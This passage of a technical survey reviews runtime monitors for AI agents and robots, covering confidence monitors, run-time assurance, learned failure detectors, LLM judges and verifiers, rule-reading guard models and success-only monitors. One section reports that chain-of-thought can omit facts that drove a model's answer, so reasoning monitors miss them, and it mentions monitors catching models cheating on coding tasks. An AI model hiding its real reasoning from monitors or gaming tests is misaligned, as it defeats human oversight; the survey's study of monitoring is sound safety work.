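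| Progress through the run | Agent's stated confidence | GLM-5.1 as monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.555 | 0.622 |
| 50% | 0.560 | 0.680 |
| 90% | 0.701 | 0.767 |
| 100% | 0.933 | 0.806 |

The monitor was more accurate than the agent's own confidence until late in the run, when the agent became more accurate. The researchers think early confidence is unreliable because agents keep changing direction. On BrowseComp, agents changed direction at least once in 87% of runs, so a confidence given halfway through often described a line of search that the agent later dropped. The count of failed searches keeps growing even when the agent changes direction. By the end, the agent has settled on an answer and can judge how well the evidence supports it, which a count of failed searches measures poorly.

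This is only mildly encouraging for monitors. At mid-run, the monitor's AUROC was 0.680, which means it ranked almost a third of the pairs of failed and successful runs in the wrong order. The two scores also measured different things, because the agent's prompt asked how likely its next step was to turn up useful information, while the monitor rated the risk that the whole run would fail. The experiment covered one agent and one benchmark. GLM-5.1 differed from the agent in both its training and the criteria it applied, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of a different model from that of a different standard.

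In a larger test, from radiology, the monitors did the same job as the system they checked. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, monitored a commercial product that looks for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. The hospital could see the product's results but not how it reached them. The researchers trained five neural networks of different designs on 18,370 public scans, ran them alongside the product on 2,919 other scans, and used the number of networks that agreed with it as a measure of confidence.

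The product was wrong on 592 scans, and at least one of the five networks disagreed with it on 454 of these. If any disagreement counts as an alarm, recall was 77%. The false-alarm rate was high, at 36%, because at least one network also disagreed on 848 of the 2,327 scans that the product got right. On the other 138 scans that the product got wrong, all five networks agreed with its verdict. Fang and colleagues describe this as 4% of cases, which is roughly its share of all scans, but it is 23% of the product's errors.

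If their errors were independent, each of the five networks would have to be wrong on about 75% of the 592 scans to produce so much unanimity. It is far more likely that some scans misled all of them. Most of the 138 images support this explanation, because they showed either a very faint bleed or something that looked like blood, such as a calcium deposit. Fang and colleagues worry that a unanimous wrong verdict could give doctors false confidence. They also could not find out whether the manufacturer had trained its product on the same public scans. Even if it had not, all six systems analyzed the same image. A sixth or seventh network probably helps less than a second scan a few hours later.

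### Other sensors and past runs

New data can reveal facts that can't be inferred from the old data. In a simulator, a monitor can read the true state of the world, including the exact position of every object, and robot benchmarks score runs this way. A real kitchen has no such record. Software environments are closer to the simulator, because a monitor can list the files in a directory or run a test suite without relying on the agent's description of them.

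An extra sensor covers only what it measures. A side camera would show that the lid is open but not that the robot packed the wrong things. Sensors can also fail together, for example when steam from a pan fogs both cameras. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Hardware engineers therefore analyse shared causes of failure and change their designs to remove them, instead of assuming that duplicates will fail independently.

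A monitor can also compare the current run with a record of hundreds of earlier ones, which shows how long a lid usually takes to close. The policy may contain no such estimate. The value of the comparison depends on how relevant the earlier runs are to the current one. A taller box may set off the alarm although nothing is wrong, and a lid resting on an obstruction at the usual height will look normal.

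### Reading the policy from outside

A policy's network may also contain signs of trouble that do not affect its report. Several robot monitors use these internal signs. For language models, the simplest approach uses the probabilities the model assigns to the words it writes, on the theory that an agent in difficulty writes less predictable text. In *Last Step Matters*, none of the measures based on these probabilities exceeded a mean AUROC of 0.60 halfway through a run, and adding them to stated confidence did not improve on stated confidence alone.

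A monitor that reads the internal activity of the policy's network can detect only what that network has registered, however good the reading method. If the camera never showed the raised corner, the network's activity contains no information about it.

Written reasoning is easier to read, but it can leave out things that affected the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) studied this on ordinary prediction tasks where the model had no reason to hide anything. In one task, a small language model, Qwen3-8B, reasoned in writing and then chose among ten thyroid conditions from a patient's record. The researchers deleted one fact from the record, such as the patient's sex, and sampled the model's answers many times with and without that fact.

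If the model reaches the correct diagnosis 50% of the time with a fact and 40% without it, then at least 10 of every 50 correct answers, or 20%, depended on that fact. By this method, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers, and an entry about the thyroid hormone thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The written reasoning almost never used either fact, according to labels from a second language model, a sample of which the researchers checked by hand.

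A model's written reasoning can be incomplete even when the model needs it to reach the correct answer. Bürger and colleagues found such omissions when they counted only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without reasoning first. This ruled out an earlier explanation, that the model already had its answer and wrote the reasoning afterwards to justify it.

The largest model tested had 31 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the method cannot show whether any single answer depended on the omitted fact. The paper also cites a 2025 study in which monitors that read written reasoning were highly reliable at catching models that cheated on coding tasks. The paper's proposed explanation is that an influence will appear in the text if the model needs many consecutive steps to work it out, whereas a brief or diffuse one may not. The influence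 of a misjudged lid height could easily be brief, and a guard model that reads the robot's reasoning would then find no mention of it to question.

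## Monitors built from a list of named failures

Designers can specify failures in advance as physical limits, as whole runs or single steps that people have labeled, or as rules in ordinary language. Each method requires a different kind of preparation and misses different failures.

### Safety envelopes

In run-time assurance, a monitor can override the controller instead of only raising an alarm. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) introduces the idea with an incident from May 2016, in which a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The unconscious pilot could not respond to the automated voice warnings or to an instructor shouting over the radio. A system called Auto GCAS then took control,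 levelled the wings and pulled out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Simplex, a well-known form of run-time assurance, has an unverified advanced controller, a simpler backup controller that engineers have proved safe, and a decision module that switches between them. The engineers have to specify the limits the machine must respect, a mathematical model of how it moves, and the backup manoeuvre. From these they calculate a boundary, often called a safety envelope, inside which the backup can still prevent a violation of those limits.

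The boundary has to lie well inside the limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall, travelling at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no controller can now prevent the crash.

Suppose a car drives towards a wall at speed $v$. Its brakes can slow it at a rate $b$, the advanced controller can accelerate it at up to $a$, and the decision module checks the situation every $\Delta$ seconds. The module should hand over to the brakes when the distance to the wall falls below

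$$d_{\text{switch}} = v\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}a\Delta^2 + \frac{(v+a\Delta)^2}{2b}.$$

The first two terms give the distance the car might cover before the next check. The last gives the braking distance from the speed it might have reached by then. At 20 m/s, with $b = 5$ m/s², $a = 2$ m/s² and a check every 0.1 seconds, the car might cover 2.0 metres and then need 40.8 metres to stop, so the module switches at 42.8 metres.

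A module that compared the remaining distance only with the car's current braking distance of 40 metres would switch too late. It could let the advanced controller continue with 41 metres left, and at the next check the car would have 39 metres left but need 40.8 to stop.

This rule uses only distance and speed, so it applies whatever the cause of the danger. It would stop a car whether its neural network had misread the scene or its driver had fainted. Engineers therefore need to anticipate only the collision, not everything that might cause one. Hobbs and colleagues add that developers can change the advanced controller without repeating the proof.

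The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the car model, though. If rain cuts the braking rate from 5 to 4 m/s², a car that starts braking 42.8 metres from the wall hits it at about 7.6 m/s. The decision module also needs the wall's position, which in a robot or self-driving car often comes from a neural network.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use large learned models. (A cyber-physical system is a machine in which software controls physical parts.) The perception software would report its uncertainty and the conditions under which it is reliable, and would output "unknown" when those conditions do not hold. The paper is a research agenda and does not test the proposal. Such reports would help when the network has high uncertainty about whether there is a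 wall, but not when it misses a wall with high confidence.

An envelope also includes only the limits engineers wrote down. A limit on gripper force would stop the household robot from crushing the storage box, but the robot could leave the lid ajar without exceeding that limit.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the backup controller, a task that can be difficult for complicated machines. Its decision module checks each plan as the machine runs and keeps the last safe one in reserve.

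Suppose the car is 45 metres from the wall at 20 m/s and the advanced controller commands acceleration. The backup controller extends this command into a complete plan to accelerate for 0.1 seconds and then brake to a standstill. The decision module simulates the plan and finds that the car would stop 2.2 metres short of the wall, so it stores the plan and carries out the first command. A tenth of a second later, the advanced controller commands acceleration again. The new plan would need 43.6 metres and only 43.0 remain, so the module rejects it and brakes, following the rest of the stored plan.

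Mehmood and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe whatever either controller outputs, provided it starts with a safe plan and the module accepts only safe ones. If the simulation takes too long, the module continues with the stored plan. The proof would also hold for a module that rejected every new plan, so they prove separately that the advanced controller keeps control if its commands always leave the machine a way to stay safe and the other controller and the module work as well as possible. In a simulation of 15 F-16s crossing a circle, all the aircraft kept at least 1,500 feet apart, although the same kind of neural-network controllers had caused a collision when used alone.

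The engineers still have to say which states are safe. Mehmood and colleagues give steering to the side of the road and stopping as an example of a safe plan for a self-driving car. Cruise's robotaxi was pulling over when it dragged the pedestrian. A decision module whose model included only the road and other traffic would have approved pulling over.

### Classifiers trained on labelled runs

Many failures have no simple physical limit that a monitor could check. For example, it is hard to write a formula over joint angles that separates a neatly folded cloth from a crumpled one, but people can label recordings of both to train a classifier.

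*SAFE* (2025) describes a detector for vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Each time the policy chooses its next movements, a small network takes the numbers produced by the policy's last layer and outputs a risk score. One version gives each step a score between 0 and 1 and keeps a running total. Another uses an LSTM, a network that carries information forward from earlier steps.

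People only have to label each whole run. Training then raises the score at every step of the failed runs and lowers it at every step of the successful ones.

The researchers held some tasks back to test whether the detector, SAFE, worked beyond its training tasks. On a real robot arm, they recorded 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each of 13 tasks and reserved three of the tasks for testing. In simulation, they tried four combinations of policy and benchmark. The version of SAFE that adds up scores averaged an AUROC of 0.81 on the training tasks and 0.78 on the held-out tasks. A simpler method, which compares the policy's internal numbers with stored examples from successes and failures, also reached 0.81 on the training tasks but only 0.74 on the held-out ones. The trained network's advantage appeared mainly on new tasks, and not with every policy. With one policy, a method that measures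 how much successive movement plans disagree did better on held-out tasks than either version of SAFE.

In two of the simulated failures that *SAFE* illustrates, the robot missed its grasp and went on to place an object it was not holding. The detector raised an alarm in both cases. The policy's internal numbers resembled those from other failures, even though its movements continued as normal.

A robot may fail at a new task in a familiar way, such as by missing its grasp on a mug just as it did on a pot. The results show that the detector can recognize fairly familiar failures in tasks it was not trained on, but they don't show whether it would react to a failure unlike anything in its training data.

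Labelling whole runs can count correct actions as part of a failure. If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, the training data treat the good grasp as part of the failure. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) keep these easily collected labels but use two penalties to train the detector to find the moment of failure.

One penalty compares a failed run with a successful one by looking only at the highest score in each:

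$$\max\bigl(0,\; m - \max_t s_t^{\text{fail}} + \max_t s_t^{\text{success}}\bigr).$$

Here $s_t$ is the risk score at step $t$, and $m$ is the margin by which the failed run's peak should exceed the successful run's. Suppose the scores in a failed run are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8, the highest score in a successful run is 0.3, and the margin is 1. The penalty is 1 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.5, so training raises the 0.8 and lowers the 0.3, but does not adjust the scores for the early steps of the failed run.

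The other penalty applies within a failed run. The sharpest rise in the score, here from 0.2 to 0.7, serves as a guess at when the failure began. The average score after the rise must exceed the average before it by a second margin to avoid the penalty. In the example the averages are 0.75 after and 0.13 before, so with a margin of 0.5 there is no penalty.

Park and colleagues isolated the effect of this training method by comparing it with an otherwise identical detector that applied the run's label to every step. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of successful runs without an alarm. Guessing gives 50%. Their method scored about 19 percentage points higher with each of two policies. It also scored higher than SAFE on held-out tasks, 89% to 80% with one policy in simulation and 91% to 80% on a set of real tasks with cubes. On the cube tasks used for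 training, however, SAFE scored 99% and the new method 97%. On the held-out tasks of another simulated benchmark, the new method scored 71%, barely above the 70% for a simple comparison with stored examples.

These detectors assess what has already happened, or at most what the policy's network has registered. A robot holding a lid at a slight angle may look fine until its next movement jams the lid on the rim. *REAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) adds a forecast. Its monitor, ReAP, has a detector that scores the current camera image without using the policy's internal numbers. A second network combines a compressed description of that image with the policy's proposed movements to predict the description of the scene afterwards. The detector's scoring layer then rates the predicted scene. An alarm goes off if either the present or the predicted risk crosses its threshold.

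ReAP also learns from labels on whole runs. In a failed run, the target score rises steadily from 0 at the first frame to 1 at the last, so early frames that look normal count less as failures. This is rougher than trying to find the moment of failure, because the target at the halfway point is 0.5 whether the robot went wrong at the start or the end.

Liu and colleagues' main measure rewards early alarms by giving a monitor credit for each failure it catches, equal to the fraction of the run still left. The monitor gets full credit for each successful run in which it raises no alarm, and failed and successful runs carry equal weight as groups. ReAP scored highest in all four simulated settings, with 0.70 against 0.62 for the next-best monitor in one of them. Its balanced accuracy there was 77%, lower than the 81% of a competing monitor called FIPER, but its alarms in failed runs came a third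 of the way through on average, compared with about four-fifths for FIPER. These averages count a missed failure as an alarm at the end of the run.

The forecast does use the proposed movements, since the predictor's balanced accuracy fell from 76% to 67% when Liu and colleagues replaced them with movements from another run of the same task. But forecasting improved the complete monitor only modestly. In the same setting, the image detector scored 0.67 on the main measure alone and 0.70 when combined with the forecast. On a real robot, ReAP did best at stacking plates and picking up cubes, while SAFE did slightly better at folding cloth. The main results include no test on held-out tasks.

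Results from different papers cannot be combined into one ranking. Liu and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 69% for SAFE, while Park and colleagues, using the same policy and benchmark, measured 82% on training tasks and 78% on held-out tasks. The two groups recorded different runs and set their alarm thresholds differently.

All these classifiers need recorded failures, and a good policy produces few of them. *SAFE* left out a task in which the robot picks up a drink can because the policy succeeded 98% of the time. AHA (2024) and Guardian (2025), two detectors built on models that read both images and text, use manufactured failures instead. A program alters a successful run so that it fails, for example by making the gripper miss the object or reach for the wrong one. Guardian's program also puts errors into the robot's plan. Because the program introduced the fault, it can label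 the type of failure as well as whether the run failed. But it can introduce only faults that someone thought to include, so the detectors' training data amount to an explicit list of failures.

### Verifiers trained on marked mistakes

Rahman and colleagues also used TRAVERSE, their benchmark of agent runs with marked mistakes, to test whether language models could find the mistakes that people had found. The benchmark has 1,423 runs and 44,341 steps. A model reads a whole run and either names the first wrong step or reports that there is none.

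Six frontier models served as judges. The best found the exact first mistake in 26.8% of failed software-engineering runs and 32.3% of failed computer-use runs. The table gives results on the software-engineering runs for four of the six. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Judge | Exact first mistake | Within three steps | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
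| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27% | 46% | 71% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12% | 31% | 62% | 34% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22% | 49% | 82% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7% | 17% | 32% | 17% |

Scoring judges on whether they name the exact step is a little harsh, since human annotators did not always agree on the step either, and a warning two steps away from the mistake could still be useful. The false-alarm rates are a more serious problem. GPT-5.5 caught most failures but also flagged over half of the successful runs. Opus 4.6 flagged far fewer successful runs but missed two-thirds of the failures, so it could not locate the mistakes in them.

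Judges had higher F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) in computer use than in software engineering, mostly because failures were more common there. The best scores were 88% and 70%, and Rahman and colleagues conclude that judges detect failure much more reliably in computer use. But three-quarters of the computer-use runs in the benchmark had failed, so a judge that flagged every run without reading it would have had an F1 of 86%. GPT-5.5 came close to doing that, flagging about 80% of the successful runs.

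All six judges are now older models, and their successors may do better. Rahman and colleagues took a different approach and trained a small verifier, Scout, with 4 billion parameters. They trained it on 1,904 runs in which every step was labeled correct or incorrect.

The labels do not include the reasons a step is wrong, so the researchers gave another model, Gemini 3 Flash, the runs with the correct labels and had it write out the reasoning. They kept only explanations whose verdicts matched the labels at every step. They first trained Scout to imitate these explanations, then had it write its own and rewarded it for correct verdicts.

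Most steps are correct, so the reward must not favor a verifier that simply calls every step correct. In a failed run of 30 steps with three wrong, such a verifier would get all 27 correct steps right and none of the wrong ones. Averaging those two rates would give it a score of 0.5, so Rahman and colleagues multiply them, which gives it zero. The product makes up 70% of the reward, and the other 30% depends on whether Scout correctly decided that the run as a whole contained a mistake. Without this second part, early training would often give no signal, because the product stays at zero until the verifier catches at least one wrong step.

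Rahman and colleagues report that Scout located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger judges, including in scientific data analysis, which its training had left out. They also used Scout to choose among five recorded attempts at each of the 89 computer-terminal tasks in Terminal-Bench. Scout estimated the chance that each attempt was correct, and the researchers kept the one with the highest estimate. This raised the success rate from 81.8% for a single attempt to 90.2%, a gain of seven or eight tasks. The rate was 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose from the same attempts.

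The gains were smaller elsewhere. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-engineering tasks, Scout's choices raised the success rate from 75.6% to 78.0%, while Gemini 3 Flash's choices raised it to 77.4%. On the scientific tasks, the success rate rose from 50.1% to 53.2%.

Choosing among finished attempts is easier than monitoring one attempt as it happens. Scout only has to rank a good attempt above a bad one, so it needs no alarm threshold, and it can read each attempt to the end. But this works only if the agent can start again from the same point. A coding agent can work on five copies of a repository, but a robot that has spilled a box of screws cannot undo the spill. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a verifier could flag mistakes during a run, but it would then have to judge a step without knowing what followed.

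### Guard models that read rules

Scout learned its standard from the mistakes marked in TRAVERSE, so a user who wants a different standard has to retrain it. A guard model avoids this by taking the rules as part of its input. A shop that forbids its chatbot to promise refunds, for example, can later allow it to by editing a line of the rules.

Developers trained early guard models on a fixed list of harms, such as threats or instructions for making weapons. Newer models, including DynaGuard, accept whatever rules the user supplies. The input contains a numbered list of rules followed by the conversation or record of actions to check, and the model must work out which rules apply. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) describes a guard model whose verdict also includes the number of any broken rule, so that a person can check the verdict against the text.

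However, a guard model can give the right verdict without relying on the rule. If a chatbot insults a customer, the model may flag the message because insults were common among the violations in its training data, whether or not the shop's list mentions them. Ordinary accuracy tests cannot reveal this because the insult and the rule against it always appear together in them.

Li and colleagues tested whether models rely on the rules they are given. They took examples that broke at least one rule and removed only the rules each one broke. The behaviour was now permitted, so a model that relied on the rules should have changed its verdict from "unsafe" to "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a model trained specifically to check behaviour against a list of rules, did so in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model half its size, did so in 64%, and in 82% when it reasoned in writing first.

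The comparison with Qwen3-4B without reasoning is hard to interpret because its F1 score was only 27% with the full list of rules. Some of its "safe" verdicts may reflect a general tendency to pass things. With written reasoning, Qwen3-4B found violations about as well as DynaGuard-8B (F1 of 55% and 57%), yet one of the two responded to the deletion more than twice as often as the other.

Overlap between rules might explain part of the result. If a list has one rule against sharing customer data and another against sharing home addresses, one may still forbid the behaviour after the other is deleted. But the models had the same lists, so overlap can hardly explain the gap between 36% and 82%.

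The presence of a list of rules clearly affected DynaGuard-8B's verdicts. When Li and colleagues removed the whole list, all three models passed almost everything, so their F1 scores fell below 6%. But DynaGuard-8B's verdicts seem to have been only loosely connected to the particular rule.

A test that reordered the rules supports the same conclusion. Shuffling or reversing a list of rules does not change what it forbids, but it reduced DynaGuard-8B's accuracy on another benchmark from 82% to 74%. Qwen3-4B's accuracy with written reasoning stayed at about 77%.

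Li and colleagues designed these tests to motivate their own guard model, so they had an interest in showing weaknesses in existing ones. They trained their model on varied lists and required it to tie each "unsafe" verdict to a numbered rule. On a benchmark that includes shuffled lists and deleted rules, it was right 72.2% of the time, against 71.8% for DynaGuard-8B. It has half as many parameters, but the small difference in accuracy suggests that their training has not solved the problem.

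A guard model that relies on familiar patterns is most likely to fail on unusual rules. Almost any model will flag a robot that throws a knife. But if a household adds the rule "leave the lid of the bread box open", common sense won't identify a closed lid as a violation, so the model has to use the written rule. The deletion test did not measure this directly, since it removed rules instead of adding strange ones. Before relying on a guard model, an operator can delete a rule that a recorded run broke, then add one that forbids something harmless the run did, and check whether the verdict changes each time.

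## Monitors built from examples of success

Even a single policy doing a simple task can fail in many ways. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), Xu, Nguyen and colleagues had a robot try to put a square part on a peg. In different runs, the same policy dropped the part early, dropped it late, left it tilted on the peg or never picked it up. A list of these failures would still lack examples of new kinds of failure. Staging failures to record them can also endanger the robot and its surroundings, as Römer, Kobras and colleagues point out in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025).

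A monitor built only from successful runs avoids both problems. Successful runs are also easier to obtain, because many robot policies learn by imitating human demonstrations, and people normally demonstrate a task by doing it correctly.

### The assumption behind the method

A monitor built from examples of success works only if failures look different from successes in the data it receives. Suppose a designer sets the alarm threshold so that 5% of successful runs score above it. If the scores of failed runs have the same distribution, about 5% of failures will also score above it, and the monitor will detect failures no better than raising alarms at random.

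Monitors built from examples of success rely on failures looking different from successes, and whether they do depends on the signal as well as the failure. If a storage box's lid catches on the rim while the gripper follows its usual path, a monitor that reads only the gripper's path will miss the failure. A successful run may also look unusual because of something harmless, such as a new tablecloth.

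### Sentinel and the agreement between plans

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes Sentinel, which combines two monitors. The first compares successive plans. The policies in these experiments plan 16 movements at a time, carry out the first four or eight, and then plan again from a new observation. If the robot carries out four movements, the last 12 in the old plan cover the same moments as the first 12 in the new one. These overlapping movements should roughly agree if nothing unexpected has happened.

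Comparing two individual plans would be misleading, though, because these diffusion policies can produce different plans for the same scene. They start from random numbers and refine them step by step into a plan. A robot facing an obstacle might plan to pass it on the left in one sample and on the right in another, and both could work. Sentinel therefore samples a batch of plans each time (32 or 256, depending on the task) and compares the two batches.

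Agia and colleagues call this comparison STAC, for statistical measures of temporal action consistency. One version uses a distance known as maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\hat D = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)], \qquad k(x,y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{\beta}\right).$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are the overlapping parts of plans from the old batch, and $b$ and $b'$ are the same parts of plans from the new batch. The function $k$ measures similarity. It equals 1 for identical plans and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by $\beta$. The monitor's score is the running total of these distances,

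$$\eta_t = \sum_{i=1}^{j} \hat D_i,$$

where $j$ is the number of comparisons so far.

For example, suppose a single number represents each plan, −1 if the gripper passes the obstacle on the left and +1 if it passes on the right, and let $\beta = 4$. Two plans on the same side have a similarity of 1, and two on opposite sides have a similarity of $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37.

| Old batch | New batch | Distance |
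|---|---|---|
| Half left, half right | Half left, half right | 0.68 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.68 = 0 |
| Half left, half right | All right | 0.68 + 1 − 2 × 0.68 = 0.32 |
| All left | All right | 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.37 = 1.26 |

The first row shows why Sentinel compares batches. Two plans picked at random from these batches would disagree half the time, even though the batches are the same. In the second row, the policy has settled on one side, which adds a little to the score. In the third, it has reversed its decision. With a threshold of 1.5, one reversal would not set off the alarm, but a second would, because it would bring the total to 2.53.

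Agia and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the final totals from successful runs, using 50 runs for each simulated task and 10 for a real one. In the simulated Close Box task, two robot arms had to close a box with three lids, and the researchers varied the box's size beyond what the policy had trained on. Where the policy mostly failed erratically, such as by colliding with the lids, STAC caught 99% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 6%.

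### Robots that are consistently wrong

A robot can carry out a bad plan without changing it. If every plan in every batch passes on the right, the distances are all zero, even if the robot is heading for the wrong shelf. A household robot that sets a lid down crooked and smoothly withdraws its arm would also get a low score.

This happened in Cover Object, another simulated task, where two arms had to spread a cloth over a box. The policy tended to let go of the cloth too early, but its plans stayed consistent, and STAC caught only 12% of the failures.

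Sentinel's second monitor is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. It receives a description of the task, a video of the run so far at about one frame per second, the time elapsed and the time limit. It is prompted to write its own questions about what is moving, answer them, and then classify the run as "ok" or "failure". The time limit matters because a half-closed box may be fine after ten seconds but not after thirty. When GPT-4o received only the latest image instead of the video, it flagged every successful run of Close Box, apparently because it could not tell whether the lids were closed or just out of view.

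Agia and colleagues queried GPT-4o twice per run, and it took 14 seconds on average to reply. They accept this delay because a robot that has stalled or drifted off course seldom needs an immediate response, and STAC handles sudden failures. Sentinel raises an alarm if either STAC or the GPT-4o monitor does.

| Test | STAC recall | Language model recall | Sentinel recall | Sentinel false-alarm rate |
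|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close Box, mostly erratic failures | 99% | 77% | 100% | 13% |
| Close Box, mostly failures to make progress | 65% | 88% | 96% | 14% |
| Cover Object | 12% | 85% | 88% | 11% |
| Push Chair, real robot | 80% | 90% | 100% | 10% |

The paper reports that Sentinel detects over 97% of unknown failures. That figure covers single-task diffusion policies on mobile robots. The real-world tests were ten failed and ten successful attempts to push a chair under a table. "Unknown" means that neither monitor had examples of failure to learn from, though the researchers provoked the failures themselves by changing the size or position of objects. The result is good evidence that the two monitors complement each other, but it doesn't show what share of failures Sentinel would catch in an ordinary kitchen.

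A weakness of STAC's running total is that it can only grow, so longer runs get higher scores, and failed runs often continue until time runs out. Römer and colleagues found that running totals worked much better on tasks where failed runs lasted much longer than successful ones, and concluded that length was the main reason they worked at all. In nearly all of the simulated tests by Xu and colleagues, STAC's alarms came after the average successful run would have finished, by which time a simple timer would also have raised the alarm.

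### FAIL-Detect and unfamiliar observations

Xu and colleagues' system, FAIL-Detect, can score what the policy observes instead of what it plans. The most reliable of the several scores they tried, logpZO, uses a neural network trained to convert observations from successful demonstrations into random noise centred on zero. The score is the converted observation's squared distance from zero, which tends to be larger for unfamiliar observations.

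The alarm threshold changes during the run because some stages of a task normally produce higher scores than others. Xu and colleagues calculate the threshold from the policy's successful runs, using a statistical method that limits false alarms on similar runs.

Researchers tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks, such as hanging a tool and passing a hammer between two arms, and on two real tasks, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. They created unfamiliar conditions by shifting a simulated camera 10 cm partway through the run, crumpling the real towel, or replacing it with a green one when the policy had trained on white and grey towels. Balanced accuracy averaged about 75% in simulation and 74% on the real robots. These averages use the best-performing score in each setting, so a designer who had to choose one score in advance would probably get somewhat lower accuracy. But the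 logpZO score would have been a sensible choice, since it came first in 10 of 16 simulated comparisons.

Computing each logpZO score took 0.033 to 0.04 seconds, compared with 1.45 seconds for STAC, which had to sample 256 plans. The logpZO alarms often matched visible events, such as the square part slipping from the gripper or the hammer falling during the handover.

In tests on real robots, when Xu and colleagues calculated the threshold only from runs in familiar conditions, some of the scores they tried flagged every run in the new conditions, including the successful ones. Many of those successes were slow or jerky, and the researchers suggest that perhaps they should count as failures. That may be right, but it changes the standard after the monitor has been tested, and an alarm about a slowly folded towel is still false if the owner is satisfied with the result.

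### Requiring two warning signs

A policy may handle an unfamiliar scene well. Römer and colleagues' method, FIPER, therefore raises an alarm only when the scene is unfamiliar and the policy's plans are also uncertain.

FIPER measures unfamiliarity with two neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce its outputs on observations from successful runs. Their outputs nearly match on familiar observations and differ more on new ones, so FIPER uses the difference as the score.

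FIPER measures the uncertainty of a batch of plans by its entropy, which is low when the plans fall into a few tight clusters and high when they are scattered. Suppose a designer divides the gripper's possible positions into ten bins. If half the plans fall in the far-left bin and half in the far-right, the entropy is ln 2, or 0.69. If they spread evenly over all ten, it is ln 10, or 2.30. The plans in the first case are further apart on average than those in the second, but they give the policy two clear options, and either may work. FIPER adds up both scores over a short window of recent steps, so a long run does not get a high score merely because it is long.

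Römer and colleagues used 50 successful runs for each of three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object into place) and 10 for each of two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair). FIPER's balanced accuracy averaged 78%, compared with 69% for logpZO and 68% for STAC. In failed runs, its alarms came on average 30% of the way through.

FIPER caught about 91% of failures but also flagged 35% of successful runs, which would be tiresome in a home. A stricter type of threshold cut the false-alarm rate to 16%, but the monitor then caught only 72% of failures. When either warning sign could trigger the alarm alone, the monitor caught every failure but flagged 95% of successful runs. Sentinel can let either of its monitors raise the alarm because each has a fairly low false-alarm rate.

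FIPER needs little computation for the small policies in these tests. Large vision-language-action models take longer to produce each plan, so sampling a batch of plans at every step takes a lot of computation.

### VLA-FAIL and a single plan

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, avoid this cost by comparing the one plan the robot is already following with the next one. For a single direction of movement, the score is

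$$\hat s = \frac{1}{v}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|a_i^{\text{old}} - a_i^{\text{new}}\right|,$$

where $n$ is the number of overlapping steps and $v$ is the distance between the lowest and highest positions in the overlapping part of the new plan. (The full score averages this over three directions, and $v$ has a minimum value so that a nearly stationary robot does not get an enormous score.)

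Suppose the old plan moves the gripper through 10, 11, 12 and 13 cm, and the new plan moves it through 10.5, 11.5, 12.5 and 13.5 cm. The plans differ by 0.5 cm and the new one covers 3 cm, so the score is 0.17. If the robot is easing a lid into place, the old plan might be 10.0, 10.1, 10.2 and 10.3 cm and the new one 10.5, 10.6, 10.7 and 10.8 cm. The difference is still 0.5 cm, but the new plan covers only 0.3 cm, so the score is 1.67. Dividing by the distance covered raises the score for delicate movements, where half a centimetre matters much more. VLA-FAIL then smooths the score by giving each new value a weight of only 0.1, so that one change of plan does not set off the alarm.

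A second score measures how far the numbers in the policy's last layer are from their averages over the demonstrations used to fine-tune the policy, relative to how much each number normally varies. If one number usually varies by 1 and another by 0.1, a departure of 3 in the first counts as much as a departure of 0.3 in the second. An alarm goes off if either score crosses its threshold.

Seligmann and colleagues tested VLA-FAIL on two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and X-VLA, with six real tasks and about 80 runs of each. They report the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds. A perfect monitor scores 1, and guessing scores roughly the share of runs that failed. VLA-FAIL scored between 0.86 and 1.00 with X-VLA and between 0.63 and 0.96 with π0.5.

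The second score helps detect failures early, but it can reduce accuracy. With π0.5 on a kitchen task, the comparison of plans scored 0.99 alone and 0.74 when combined with the second score. Seligmann and colleagues favour the combination because each score did badly on some tasks. The whole system increased the time to produce a plan from 77 to 78 milliseconds for π0.5 and from 136 to 139 milliseconds for X-VLA.

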